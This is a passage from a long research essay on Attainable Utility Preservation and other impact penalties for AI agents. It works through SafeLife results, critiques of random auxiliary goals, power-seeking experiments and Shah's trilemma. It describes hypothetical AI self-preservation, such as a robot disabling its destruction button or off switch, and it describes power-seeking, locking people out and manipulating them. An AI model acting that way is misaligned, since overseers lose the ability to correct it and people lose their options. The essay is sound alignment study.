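The same idea may explain why AUP did so much worse in prune-still-easy than in append-spawn. Turner and colleagues found this puzzling because append-spawn seems far harder. In prune-still-easy, the agent's job is to destroy red patterns, and the side effect is destroying green ones. These two actions may look much alike in a gray picture. If they do, the penalty can't discourage one without discouraging the other, and an agent that still does its job must be willing to accept the penalty. In the append tasks, the agent's job is to build, while much of the damage comes from destroying, so a goal based on pictures is more likely to distinguish the two. No experiment has tested this explanation.

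Another possibility is that the penalty acts as a *shaping* reward, an extra reward that helps the agent learn its task. Designing one normally requires knowledge of the task. Turner and colleagues raise this possibility because AUP agents learned so quickly. In append-still-easy, the AUP agent only began training on its task after 1.1 million steps, yet it caught up with the ordinary agent by step 2.5 million and was ahead by step 2.8 million. The penalty may, for example, have discouraged pointless wandering.

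If so, AUP agents might do less damage because they finish sooner. This could account for part of the result in append-spawn, where their episodes were 67% as long as the ordinary agent's. But their side effects were only 39% of the ordinary agent's, so their damage per step was also about 40% lower. In append-still, AUP agents caused less damage even though they spent more time in the level, so finishing sooner can't explain the result there.

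A simple control experiment would help separate these explanations by penalizing the agent for changing the encoder's number itself, without using Q-values. If that worked as well as AUP, the benefit would come mostly from keeping the picture the same, not from preserving the agent's ability to achieve other goals. Turner and colleagues didn't include this control. One of the reviewers suggested using the SafeLife reward as the auxiliary goal, which would show how much the result depends on the auxiliary goal being different from the task.

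### What came afterward

Nobody seems to have published a replication of the SafeLife experiment by late 2026. Turner's thesis restates the original results. For their later test, in which the designers reveal a goal after ten steps, Turner and colleagues went back to two small gridworlds.

Other researchers have worked on side effects in SafeLife without testing AUP again. In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained a separate "safe" agent only to minimize SafeLife's own measure of side effects. They then penalized the main agent when its action probabilities differed from the safe agent's. A safe agent trained on one task could guide main agents in other tasks without further training, and the results were competitive with penalizing side effects directly. Miret and colleagues tested their agents on 100 levels outside the training set,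 which is a harder test than the main AUP experiment. But their safe agent learned from a direct measure of side effects, which AUP is meant to do without.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps AUP's formula, comparing each action with a cautious default. But it measures the difference using evaluators that designers choose, such as smaller language models, rather than random goals.

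## When do random goals miss what people care about?

The gridworlds and SafeLife boards contained little besides the things an agent could disrupt, such as a crate or a pattern of living cells, but a real room contains far more. Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind who developed relative reachability, objects that random goals will mostly reward things nobody cares about, such as particular arrangements of air molecules, when they are defined over a detailed description of the world. Breaking a vase would then hardly affect the agent's ability to achieve them.

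### A broken vase among air molecules

A short calculation, which comes from neither Krakovna nor the AUP papers, shows how quickly the signal fades. Suppose a vase is either whole or broken, and the air in the room has N possible arrangements. The robot can bring about any arrangement and keep it, and it can break the vase but not mend it. It can therefore choose among 2N states before it breaks the vase and N states afterward. With IID uniform rewards, the best of k states is worth k/(k + 1) on average, so breaking the vase costs a random goal

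2N/(2N + 1) − N/(N + 1) = N / ((2N + 1)(N + 1))

per step on average. If N is 1, the loss is 0.167. If N is 1,000, it is about 0.0005. A goal that gives 1 for a whole vase and 0 for a broken one loses everything in both cases.

A thousand arrangements is very few. If we record only which half of the room each of 100 molecules is in, there are already 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 10³⁰.

No robot can really put air molecules where it wants them, so suppose instead that the air drifts through all N arrangements equally often whatever the robot does. The robot then collects the average of N random rewards if the vase is whole, and the average of N others if it is broken. Both averages are close to 0.5 when N is large, so the robot gets about the same reward either way. The expected loss is about 0.163/√N, which shrinks more slowly than when the robot controls the air but still approaches zero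 as N grows.

| Arrangements of the air | Loss if the robot controls the air | Loss if the air drifts | Loss for a goal about the vase alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.05 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 1 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 4 × 10⁻³¹ | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 |

Could the designers make up for this with a higher λ? Suppose the robot earns R for doing its task safely and an extra r for doing it the harmful way, and call the total penalties before scaling P_safe and P_harm. The robot does the task safely only if λ × P_safe is less than R and λ × (P_harm − P_safe) is more than r. Some value of λ meets both conditions only if

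P_harm / P_safe > 1 + r/R.

λ doesn't appear in this condition. In the factory example, the left side was about 8.3 and the right side about 1.1, which is why such a wide range of λ worked.

Now suppose the robot can walk around the vase in ten steps or straight through it in eight. Each ordinary step changes a random goal's value by about 0.5, because it moves the robot one step closer to or further from the goal's best state. The detour's total penalty is therefore 5. With γ at 0.996 and only one arrangement of the air, breaking the vase adds about 42, so the shortcut's penalty is 46. With 1,000 arrangements, breaking the vase adds only about 0.12, so the shortcut's penalty is 4.1, which is less than the detour's. No λ will make this robot go around the vase, and raising λ makes the shortcut more attractive relative to the detour.

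Drawing more random goals wouldn't help either, since it would only estimate the same tiny average more accurately. The robot would also have to learn its Q-values to within a small fraction of 0.12, even though they can be as high as 250.

In a 2021 AXRP interview, Krakovna pointed out that starting with a high λ and gradually lowering it assumes that a broad range of λ values makes the agent both useful and careful. Krakovna had seen such a range in a small world with a box, but didn't know whether more complex environments would have one. The room with 1,000 arrangements of air has no such range.

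### Other ways of drawing the goals

The loss in the second column of the table shrinks so fast partly because uniform rewards can't exceed 1, so the best of many remaining states is nearly as good as the best of all the original states. If each reward instead comes from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, which has no upper limit, most rewards are small but a few are very large. Losing half of the states then lowers the best available reward by about 0.69 per step on average, however many states there are.

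Exponential rewards also make harmless changes look serious, even though they seem to solve the problem. If an action permanently scuffs the floor, for example, the robot loses every state it could have reached and gains equally many that differ only by the scuff. With exponential rewards, this changes a random goal's value by about 1.39 per step on average, twice as much as breaking the vase. With uniform rewards and many states, the scuff and the broken vase change the value by about the same amount. If the air drifts by itself, exponential rewards average out just as uniform ones do.

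Basing rewards on features, instead of giving every state a separate reward, is a bigger improvement. Suppose the designers list some yes-or-no features, such as whether the vase is whole and whether the window is open. Each random goal gives every feature a weight between −1 and 1, and a state's reward is the sum of the weights of the features it has. Half of these goals give a whole vase a positive weight, so breaking it lowers the attainable reward by an average of 0.25 per step. Adding a million features about air doesn't change that figure.

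Those features can still outweigh the vase, though, because permanently fixing the value of any one of them also adds 0.25 to the penalty on average. If the list has a feature for each scuff on the floor, an action that leaves four permanent scuffs has four times the penalty of breaking the vase. So the penalty now depends on which features are on the list, and a feature like "the vase is whole" is there only because somebody thought in terms of vases.

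### Does the penalty depend on how we describe the world?

Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, thinks that worrying about molecules misunderstands what impact is. *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) argues that an event feels like a big deal to us when it changes our ability to get what we want, regardless of how much it physically changes the world. Jumbling stars that nobody could ever reach would change the state of the world enormously but wouldn't matter to us. A $20,000 bonus feels just as important whether or not you know what anything is made of.

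This explains human judgments convincingly, but it relies on human goals. Nobody's plans depend on how those stars are arranged, but the value of an IID goal does if the state description includes them. For example, the room with 20 places to stand and one vase has 40 states. Jumbling the stars replaces these with 40 new states, each with its own random reward. On average, this changes a random goal's value by 0.024 per step, slightly more than breaking the vase does (0.023).

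Turner argues that outside toy worlds, the auxiliary goals should be about what the agent senses, so a robot that can't see the stars has no goals about them. In one of Turner's examples, the random goals give a weight to each pixel of the robot's camera, and somebody paints part of a wall yellow. Even if yellow pixels lower the reward for some goal, the robot can look at another part of the room, so the paint hardly matters, as it should. But the robot can look away from a broken vase just as easily, so the broken vase also hardly matters if the robot can find an equally rewarding view somewhere else.

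In a footnote to the same argument, TurnTrout accepts that we can't treat the whole world as a single state, but says any description will do if it lets us represent what we care about. People who know what they care about can check whether a description does this, but a designer who draws random goals to avoid writing down human values has no direct way to check.

For random goals, the description can also be too fine. Krakovna illustrates this with colored vases. Suppose a set of goals rewards having a vase in the room. If we start recording whether the vase is blue or green, these goals still give both colors the same reward, and the penalty doesn't change. But if we draw new random goals over the finer description, blue and green get different rewards, and the penalty changes even though the room hasn't. With one state for "vase" and one for "no vase," losing the vase lowers the reward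 attainable under an IID goal by 0.167 on average. With separate states for a blue vase and a green one, either of which the robot could choose, the average loss is 0.25.

The added detail can also hide the damage. Suppose the description has one state for the whole vase and 1,000 for the different ways its pieces can lie on the floor. If the robot can rearrange the pieces, breaking the vase removes only one of the 1,001 states the robot can reach. The average loss is about one millionth, because almost every random goal has its highest reward in some arrangement of the pieces.

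Krakovna concluded on AXRP that the description should be "as coarse as possible" while capturing every difference that matters to the human reward function. In the room with the vase, that would mean ignoring the air and the pattern of the pieces, which brings the loss back to 0.167. But we can tell that these details are safe to ignore only because we already know something about the human reward function.

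TurnTrout's *MDPs are not subjective* addresses the same issue in reply to a critic who thought that POWER depends on arbitrary modeling choices. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard formal model of states, actions and the chances of moving between states.) In the critic's example, a student describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If we count the blog's contents as part of the state, every state includes a complete log of past actions, and all states have the same POWER. Similarly, if somebody insisted that the "game over" screen in *Pac-Man* is really five googolplex different states, most goals would favor dying.

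Turner replies that the MDP is determined by the rules of the game and the designers' decisions about what information the agent receives and which actions it can take, so nobody can add states just by imagining them. An agent cannot in fact tell five googolplex "game over" screens apart. Turner accepts that if it could, optimal policies would tend to make the agent die immediately.

This answers the critic, because once an agent has been built, which states it can distinguish is a matter of fact. It helps the designer of an AUP agent much less, because the designer chooses the encoding, and a factory robot with high-resolution cameras can distinguish an enormous number of pictures of the same broken press. Turner's reply shows that the choice of encoding has definite consequences, but not that the usual choices produce a penalty that tracks what people care about.

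### What the robot cannot perceive

Turner proposes defining goals over what the agent senses, which does deal with air molecules. A robot that can't see them can't distinguish states that differ only in the air, and neither can we. N therefore falls back toward 1, and what happens to the vase noticeably affects the penalty again.

Krakovna answers that some things people can't easily perceive matter a great deal, such as poisonous gas in a room. Suppose a factory robot has no gas sensor, and one of its actions opens a gas valve. The robot's description of the world is the same after opening the valve as after doing nothing. If the robot calculates its Q-values from that description, they are the same for both actions and the penalty is zero, whatever the value of λ and however many goals the designers draw.

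If workers later collapse in front of the camera, the robot does see a change. But what it sees then depends on gas it couldn't see beforehand. TurnTrout's condition for an environment to be an MDP is that the next observation depends only on the current one and the latest action, so this environment doesn't qualify. A learning agent would average over the times with and without gas in the room, and so underestimate the danger.

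A gas sensor would help the robot detect gas, but it may also react to paint fumes and food, and every new reading gives the random goals something else to reward. Better perception therefore reduces the number of harms the robot can't detect, but makes the ones it can detect a smaller part of each goal.

A compact encoding is meant to keep the useful information and drop the rest. The SafeLife encoder, for example, reduced each view to a single number. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested a more promising source of encodings. A household robot that has learned to do tasks for people will probably have learned to recognize objects, and its neural network may contain features such as "this vase is green." The designers could define auxiliary goals as combinations of these features.

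This is plausible because the tasks people assign depend on what they care about, so a network that learns the tasks will pick up some of the distinctions that matter to people. It would also remove most of the molecules and shadows without anybody having to list them. However, Krakovna had not tried to implement it, and the features would be limited to those that helped with past tasks. For example, a robot that has only washed dishes would have had no reason to learn which cup belonged to somebody's grandmother.

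### The bucket of water

A better description would solve the problem in the cases so far. An example from the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, which Krakovna also discussed on AXRP, is harder. A robot has to cross a shallow pool, and a bucket of water is in its way. The fastest route is to run straight through and kick the bucket into the pool. Can the robot undo this?

Suppose an AI kicks over a bucket and the water spills into a pool. If people only want a bucket of water, the AI can refill it from the pool. If somebody had carefully balanced the salts in the water for an industrial process, undoing the kick takes a lot of work. If the water was from the last bath that somebody's husband took before he died, no amount of work will bring it back.

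AUP can partly distinguish the first two cases. Suppose the robot needs ten steps to refill the bucket with ordinary water and 200 steps to remake the special mixture. With γ at 0.996, the limit on the penalty for reversible changes is about 10 for the water and about 138 for the mixture, out of a possible 250. The penalty for spilling the mixture can therefore be much larger if the description includes salt levels and enough of the random goals depend on them. If the wrong mixture would also ruin a machine, a robot that predicts this will also count the loss of the machine.

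The bathwater has no such consequences. If its salts match those in the pool, a robot that tracks salt levels will treat it as ordinary water, with a penalty of at most 10. The water is precious because of where it has been and what its owner remembers. The designers could add every object's history to the description, but every other bucket of water has a history too, and random goals would give all of them equal importance.

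Turner responded that the robot would walk around the bucket anyway, since kicking it into the pool disturbs most goals and leaving it alone poses no danger. Armstrong replied that avoiding the bucket isn't always right. Almost every action does irreparable harm according to some possible goal, so a robot that avoided all such actions would do almost nothing. The robot has to kick the bucket when the water is worthless and the task is urgent, and only human preferences determine when that is.

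Krakovna offered two ways to tell these cases apart. If the robot is running to put out a fire on the other side of the pool, the designers can set a low λ, so that the task outweighs the penalty for disturbing the bucket. They can also give more weight to auxiliary goals that matter more to people, such as goals that need this particular water. Lowering λ works for a known emergency, but it makes the robot less careful with everything else on its way to the fire. Reweighting the goals works if somebody tells the robot that the water is important, or if the robot can infer this from the surroundings, such as a locked glass case around the bucket, which probably means the bucket should be left alone.

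John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, pointed out in a comment on TurnTrout's essay that people's goals are about things in their own picture of the world, which may not exist. For example, somebody who believes in ghosts may sincerely want the ghosts in their house to be happy. No physical description of the house includes the happiness of its ghosts, so it isn't clear what it would mean for a robot to preserve the ability to achieve that goal. The bathwater does exist, but its importance is also part of the owner's picture of the world.

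### One death in a crowd

Some harms are obvious but take up very little of the scene. Suppose a robot's camera shows a crowd of 1,000 people, who fill half of the picture, and the robot causes the death of one of them. Each person takes up 0.05% of the picture. If the death changes those pixels by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the average squared change over the whole picture is 0.5² × 0.0005 = 0.000125. If a passing cloud darkens the whole picture by 0.02, the average squared change is 0.0004, about three times as large.

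An autoencoder trained to minimize squared error across the picture therefore reduces its error more by recording the cloud than by recording the death. If it can keep only a few numbers, it will probably drop the death. The random goals built on those numbers then give the same rewards whether or not the person is alive, so the penalty misses the death even if the robot learns its Q-values perfectly.

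More numbers in the encoding wouldn't fully solve this. The encoding could track every person in the crowd, and random goals could give a separate weight to each person's presence. One death would then change one of the 1,000 terms in each goal's reward, but so would asking somebody to go home, if they don't come back. A λ large enough to deter the robot from killing one person would also deter it from sending one person home, and would penalize sending 20 people home 20 times as much, on average, as killing one. The *Damage* gridworld had a similar problem on a small scale, since random goals lost much less from the missing person than from the wedged crate.

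Turner expected distance to be a bigger problem than size. If a robot that roams freely has a big effect on something a mile away, its estimates for the auxiliary goals may not change at all. Discounting explains part of this. Suppose a goal rewards views that the robot can see only from a place 1,000 steps away. With γ at 0.996, the rewards there are worth at most 0.996¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1.8%, of the goal's maximum value. If the robot remotely destroyed a town there, it would lose at most that much on any such goal, or about 4.5 out of 250. Nine ordinary steps with a penalty of 0.5 each would add up to the same total.

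### What a random goal must share with the true goal

The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble the true goal closely. A commenter on TurnTrout's essay worried that an AI would need a detailed understanding of human values to judge its impact. Matthew Barnett replied that there may be a lot of room for error. An agent that only measures its impact with slightly wrong goals may still be safe, even though pursuing such a goal can cause a catastrophe. Barnett pointed to the AUP experiments, in which agents stayed able to achieve the correct goal even though it wasn't among their auxiliary goals.

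The gridworld results do support this, but largely because the boards in those experiments contained little that didn't matter. In *Options*, a state consisted of the agent's position and the crate's position, so even a random goal could depend only on those two things, and the crate's position was what mattered. If the state had also included the positions of a hundred air molecules, a random goal would have depended mostly on the air.

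A random goal can stand in for the true one only if the description used to draw it distinguishes the outcomes that people value differently. Otherwise the penalty will be zero, as it was for the poisonous gas. These distinctions must also make up enough of the random goal's reward that serious damage changes its attainable utility clearly more than ordinary work on the task does.

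## Does keeping the agent's options open keep other people's open?

A broken vase is bad because its owner can no longer put flowers in it, which the robot was never going to do. So even if the designers have found a good description of the factory, and a handful of random goals accurately measures how much the robot can still do, that measure may miss the owner's loss. On AXRP, Filan asked Turner why AUP measures the robot's loss of ability and not the person's. Turner said convenience is a big part of the reason. The designers know which actions the robot can take, but a person's possible actions are hard to quantify.

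AUP therefore works only if the agent's ability to achieve random goals tracks its ability to achieve the true goal, and its ability to achieve the true goal tracks people's ability to get what they want. The experiments mostly tested the first condition. For example, when Turner and colleagues revealed a goal after ten steps, they scored only what the agent itself could then achieve.

### What people can get through the robot

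Turner argues that the second link holds because people can redirect the robot. If they can still correct it, and it can still do the right thing, its ability limits how badly off they can be. If rewards are never negative and people need k steps to notice a problem and give the robot the true goal, they can still get at least γᵏ times the value the robot can achieve for that goal when they correct it. This is 82% of that value when γ is 0.996 and k is 50.

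This is only a floor, and people may start far above it. A good cook can make much better meals than a robot that only heats up frozen dinners. If the robot ruins the oven but not the microwave, the floor stays the same, but the cook ends up much closer to it. Turner also admitted that the robot's success isn't always a success for the person. A robot might be able to drink more coffee per minute than you can, but that doesn't help you if you wanted to drink the coffee yourself.

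A small example shows how much depends on correction. Anyone can enter any of an office's 16 rooms until the robot changes the door codes so that only it can open 15 of them. With γ at 0.996, the penalty before scaling is at most about 2 out of a possible 250, because the robot can change the codes back in two steps. For a person with a random goal about which room to be in, the best of 16 rooms is worth 0.941 per step on average and a single room is worth 0.5, so the person loses about 110 on the same scale by being locked out.

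The penalty is the same whether or not the robot opens doors when asked. If it does, the person loses only a little time waiting. If it ignores requests or is switched off for the night, the person loses the full 110.

### Why penalizing gains might protect people

AUP also penalizes the agent for becoming more able. In *Attainable Utility Preservation*, Turner describes two ways that correcting an agent can go wrong: the agent may become less able to do the right thing, or people may become less able to get the agent to do it. AUP penalizes losses to prevent the first and gains to prevent the second. If a robot takes over a workshop, for instance, it gains tools that help with nearly any goal, and the people who worked there lose them. Penalizing the robot's gain discourages the takeover, even though the formula has no term for those people.

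This rests on *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture* (Turner, 2020), which proposes that the best policy for an unaligned goal will usually cause a catastrophe, because gaining power helps the agent achieve that goal. An unaligned goal is, roughly, one that an agent could pursue perfectly without doing what we want. A catastrophe is an event that destroys people's ability to get what they want. Turner derives the conjecture from two simpler claims. The first is that people who keep control over the future can still achieve a reasonable amount of what they value. The second is that, realistically, an agent has a reason to take that control away only if doing so gains it power for its own goal.

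If both are true, designers can prevent most catastrophes by stopping the agent from gaining power, without telling it who people are or what they want.

The second claim depends on agents competing for resources. Turner imagines two agents, Ogre and Giant, that have identical reward functions but each want power for themselves. Most of what Ogre could do requires resources that Giant would also use. For the same reason, Turner expects competition between most agents, even though they want power only as a means to other goals.

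Jacob Stavrianos, whom Turner mentored, proved a related result about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, in an article on TurnTrout's site. He defines a player's power as the best expected reward they could get against the strategies the others are using. He showed that the players' combined power is never less than the fixed total, and equals it only when everyone is responding optimally to everyone else.

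Suppose a win in chess counts as 1 and a loss as 0. When two beginners play, each has a power close to 1, because either could win easily by playing perfectly, so their combined power is almost 2. Between two perfect players, the combined power is exactly 1, and one can gain only what the other loses. Stavrianos takes this to suggest that power becomes scarcer as agents get better at using their opportunities. However, the theorem assumes completely opposed interests, which a robot and its owners rarely have.

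The conjecture is informal, and Turner lists exceptions to it. An agent whose goal is to hurt people can do so without being motivated by power. An AI that mismanages a power grid could start a nuclear war without trying to gain anything. Turner also considers only a single AI, leaving out what happens when many people deploy such agents.

Turner's first claim is more convincing for humanity as a whole than for one person. Turner argues that people can usually rebuild what they value if they still have time, energy and resources, because few of our goals depend on one particular thing never happening. That may be right about civilization, but a person whose husband's last bathwater is now in the pool can't get it back. So even if the conjecture is true, it gives us reason to expect AUP to prevent takeovers, but little reason to expect it to prevent ordinary harm.

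### When people lose and the agent doesn't

A penalty on gains captures harm to others only to the extent that the agent profits. Suppose a software agent runs an online shop and, while promoting it, permanently drives a hundred other shops out of business. If most of their customers stop buying and the agent's shop picks up one shop's worth of trade, the penalty reflects only that gain. If it picks up nothing, the agent can earn as much money for any random goal as before, and the penalty may be zero even though a hundred owners have lost their living.

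Redirecting the agent doesn't fix this, because the owners of the other shops can't give it orders. Being able to correct the agent protects the people who control it, and it protects everyone else only if those people choose to use the agent for others' benefit.

People also depend on things the agent has no use for. A wheeled robot that never uses the stairs loses little mobility if it damages them, and a robot that navigates by radar can work just as well after breaking the lights. With IID goals over full states, such permanent damage still changes the penalty, but only as much as a permanent scuff on the floor would. With goals based on what the robot needs or notices, the damage may not change the penalty at all.

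In a note added to *Attainable Utility Preservation* in June 2021, Turner still expected AUP to solve a significant part of the side-effect problem for AI below human level, in cases with one agent and one person in charge. But Turner expected trouble when the agent has no body. Side effects on nearby objects usually change what a robot can do next, but distant effects may not.

This is a serious limitation now that so many AI agents work through a computer. If an agent deletes a stranger's files from a server it will never use again, its own tools and accounts don't change. The attainable utility of a goal defined over what the agent sees on its screen doesn't change either.

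The agent can also influence people without gaining any ability that the penalty measures. Turner says that AUP agents generally don't resist being switched off, but may still manipulate people if they don't gain power by it. A very capable agent might find ways to gain real power over people that the penalty doesn't measure.

### Experiments with two agents

In *Instrumental convergence*, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) tested whether the power of two agents rises and falls together. They used small gridworlds in which one agent stood for a human and the other for a powerful AI. They gave both agents random goals by drawing a reward independently from a uniform distribution for every combination of the two agents' positions.

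The human agent first learned the best policy for each of its goals while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze the human's policies and trained the AI to do as well as possible against them. They used this order because they expect a powerful AI to learn so much faster than people that, by comparison, people's behavior will seem fixed. Finally, they calculated each agent's POWER, its average ability over all the goals, in every state and measured how the two agents' POWER correlated across states.

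On a three-by-three board, the correlation was about −0.5 when the two agents' goals were independent. The human had the most POWER when it stood in the center, where it had many moves, and the AI was stuck in a corner. The agents could share a square, so they couldn't block each other. But the AI's position affected the human's rewards, and a more mobile AI could change them more.

With identical goals, the correlation was exactly 1. In that case, the human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the center and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because the AI was better at pursuing their shared goal. When Harris and Suo made the goals identical in some draws and independent in the rest, the correlation stayed negative until the goals matched in about a fifth of the draws.

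They repeated the experiment with independent goals in a maze of 31 squares, which has 961 combinations of positions.

| Discount factor γ | Agents can share a square | Correlation between the two agents' POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Yes | −0.54 |
| 0.1 | No | −0.45 |
| 0.99 | Yes | −0.32 |
| 0.99 | No | −0.45 |

When the agents couldn't share a square, short-sighted ones had less POWER next to each other because they got in each other's way. This gave them a common interest in staying apart and made the correlation less negative. For far-sighted agents, the same restriction made the correlation more negative. The AI had the most POWER in positions where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor, and the human had little POWER in those positions. This advantage appeared fairly suddenly as γ rose above 0.9.

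For AUP, the comparison between identical and independent goals matters most. If people can redirect the agent, it can work toward their goal, as in the experiment with identical goals, so keeping its options open keeps theirs open too. If they can't, the experiment with independent goals is more relevant. In that experiment, the penalty on gains helps the human, but the penalty on losses discourages the AI from moving to the corners and dead ends where it would do the human least harm. AUP hedges between these two situations by penalizing both gains and losses.

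The analogy is loose. The AI in these worlds pursued its random goals, whereas an AUP agent uses them only for measurement, so they don't reward it for trapping somebody in a corridor. The human also couldn't adapt to what the AI did. Harris describes the results as anecdotal examples from a much larger set of experiments, and notes that they depended fairly strongly on how the AI behaved while the human was learning.

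### Measuring people's power directly

Two recent works criticize AUP for protecting the agent's options rather than people's. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that it measures what an action rules out from the agent's perspective and leaves out what people can do. In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) writes that the futures AUP protects are "the agent's own options."

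The obvious alternative is to measure other people's options directly. The water vat experiment did this on a small scale, since the agent began rescuing the trapped person once its reward included how well that person could achieve a set of random goals. A longer line of research uses *empowerment*, the amount of information that a person's choice of action can carry about what happens next. Somebody who can reliably bring about any of 16 outcomes has log₂ 16 = 4 bits of empowerment. Empowerment is hard to compute, and *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) describes two shortcuts. Du and colleagues (2020) used the spread of final states that a random policy would reach, and Myers and colleagues (2024) trained a system to estimate empowerment from learned representations of states.

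Heitzig and Potham prefer a measure based on goals. In their 2026 version, a goal is any set of states that a person might want to bring about. For each possible goal g, they estimate C(g), the chance that the person would attain it, discounted for delay. The person's power in bits is then

log₂ Σ C(g)²,

where the sum runs over all the possible goals. Squaring rewards reliability. Somebody who can choose between two certain outcomes has log₂ 2 = 1 bit. Somebody who can choose only between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has log₂ (4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

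They calculate C(g) from what the robot will actually do and from a model of how people behave, mistakes included. This lets the measure distinguish the two robots in the office with 16 rooms. Before the robot changes the codes, a person who can enter any room has 4 bits of power. If the robot ignores requests after changing the codes, the person's power falls to 0 bits. If it opens doors when asked, and the wait multiplies the chance for each room by 0.99, the person still has 3.97 bits.

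Heitzig and Potham combine different people's power so that the robot can't easily make up for one person's loss with another's gain. With one natural setting, the total for a group is

−log₂ Σ 2^(−power),

with the sum running over people. Two people with 2 bits each score 1. If one has 4 bits and the other has none, the score is about −0.09, even though the bits add up to the same number. A further formula extends this over time and uncertainty, and the robot favors actions that raise the result.

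Heitzig and Potham's robot does some things that an AUP agent wouldn't. It limits how many options it offers, because people make mistakes when they have too many. With one plausible setting for human error, it offers about six. It also asks for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer 10% of the time and each step of delay discounts the result by 1%. By Heitzig and Potham's formula, the person's discounted chance of getting what they wanted is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation. A second confirmation lowers it slightly.

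But this robot also has reason to protect itself, because destroying it would permanently reduce people's power if they can do more with its help. Heitzig and Potham find that under most settings the robot would disable a button that destroys it, though it would usually leave a pause button working. The full AUP agent in *Correction* left its off-switch alone. Heitzig and Potham also expect that the robot might gain more power for itself than for people, and that it might mislead people about each other if false beliefs helped them coordinate. A designer who measures only people's power gives up AUP's direct check on the agent's own power.

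The choice of goals is also still a problem. If the description of the office also records which of two hooks a visitor's coat is on, and the possible goals include every combination of room and hook, the visitor's power rises from 4 bits to 5. Heitzig and Potham don't need to know what any particular person wants, but they need a set of goals people might have, a model of how people would pursue them, and a decision about who counts as a person. They warn that a convenient but inaccurate world model or set of goals could lead to "wishful thinking," and call for independent attempts to break the approach. So far they have worked out its consequences only in toy situations.

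Balogh measures harm to the affected person instead of lost options. Balogh proves that if neither a learner's objective nor its inputs depend on what happens to that person, it learns exactly the same behavior when we swap the labels "harmful" and "harmless." The agent therefore has to get information about the person from somewhere. An AUP agent lacks this information whenever an effect on people changes neither its observations nor its auxiliary values.

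In Balogh's test world, people ask for water and an agent has two steps to bring it. Each action gets a grade between 0 and 1 based on the worst harm to a person that the agent can't rule out after taking it. If any actions have a grade of at least ½, the agent may take only those. Suppose somebody is waiting and the water is poisoned. Handing it over gets 0. Doing something else first harms nobody immediately but leaves too little time to help safely, so it gets 0.2. Replacing the water gets 1, so it is the only action allowed.

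Networks trained this way caused no avoidable harm in 486 test episodes, no matter how much reward the agent could earn by doing its own task instead. The guarantee covers a world with only 27 kinds of situation and requires a correct model of what each action leads to. Balogh also had to specify in advance that poisoning somebody is worse than leaving them thirsty.

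## How much must the auxiliary goals say about human values?

Balogh proved that an agent needs some information about the people it might harm, but did not establish how much. The amount matters to designers, who can generate random goals in a second but may never manage to write down everything people value. Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that an impact penalty can work without any information about values.

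### Shah's trilemma

In a comment on *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the article in which Turner first described AUP, Shah argued that no impact measure can have all three of the properties we want. It should be objective, meaning that it doesn't depend on human values; safe, meaning that it rules out every catastrophic plan; and useful, meaning that the agent can still get something done.

Any two of objectivity, safety and usefulness are easy to get. Suppose no task gives a reward above 1, and the designers subtract 1.01 for everything except doing nothing. This penalty, which is Shah's example, is objective and safe, but it isn't useful because the agent never acts. An agent with no penalty is useful, and it is objective because nobody has to describe human values to build it, but it isn't safe. A penalty based on a complete and correct account of human values could be safe and useful,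 but it wouldn't be objective.

Raising λ in AUP takes the agent from no penalty to a penalty large enough to stop it from doing anything. If Shah is right and the penalty contains no information about values, every setting in between either allows some catastrophe or blocks all useful work. Shah's example was an AUP agent asked to design an elder-care robot, when the design might also help somebody build a dangerous AI. Shah suspected that AUP would either keep the agent from producing the design or permit some plan that ends in catastrophe.

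On AXRP, Filan gave a simpler reason to expect trouble. A butterfly flapping its wings may change all the weather on Earth a year later, and this probably shouldn't count as a side effect. An AI that steers a hurricane into a major city also changes the weather. It is hard to explain the difference without mentioning that people care about the city.

Krakovna agreed with Shah that a useful measure probably can't be free of values, but didn't think this was a serious problem, since designers can choose the description of the world and the weights on the goals with those values in mind. Krakovna wasn't certain that this is easier than teaching an AI human values in general, but thought a separate term for low impact might be easier for people to inspect.

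Turner wanted objectivity because impact penalties are most valuable if attempts to teach an AI our values fail, and a penalty that relies on the same teaching would probably fail too. Turner also thought it was too early to call the combination impossible, when one person had worked on AUP for two months. Shah admitted having no proof, but wanted anyone who proposes an impact measure to explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

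### Human approval through the off-switch

Turner argued that AUP can respond to human values even if its auxiliary goals contain none. If people dislike what a robot is doing, they may switch it off, and shutdown changes its ability to achieve nearly every random goal. A robot that can predict people's reactions therefore gets a larger penalty for actions they would dislike.

For the robot with 20 places to stand, shutdown changes a random goal's value by about 114 on average at γ = 0.996, so an action that raises the chance of shutdown by p adds about 114p to the penalty. Smashing the press might raise the chance by 50 percentage points, which adds 57. Even a rise of one percentage point adds 1.1, which is more than the penalty for any move that the robot can undo in one step. This could protect even the water from the dead husband's last bath, if the robot knows that his widow would try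 to shut it down.

But the effect covers only harms the robot expects people to find out about. It also shrinks if the robot could disable its off switch in time, since it would then lose little by angering people.

Shah had the opposite worry, that almost any action might make people slightly more likely to switch the agent off, so that it could do nothing. Turner accepted that this might happen. Shah also pointed out that approval doesn't let the agent do everything people want. For example, an AUP agent couldn't stop an asteroid from wiping us out, even if it knew we wanted it to.

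Shah argued that if AUP works mainly because of approval, it is a way of learning values and not an objective impact measure. Turner replied that the designers don't have to supply any learned values. Both points seem right. The designers can still draw goals at random, but the robot needs an accurate model of what people object to, and that model contains information about human values.

### Why a bad goal can still be a good gauge

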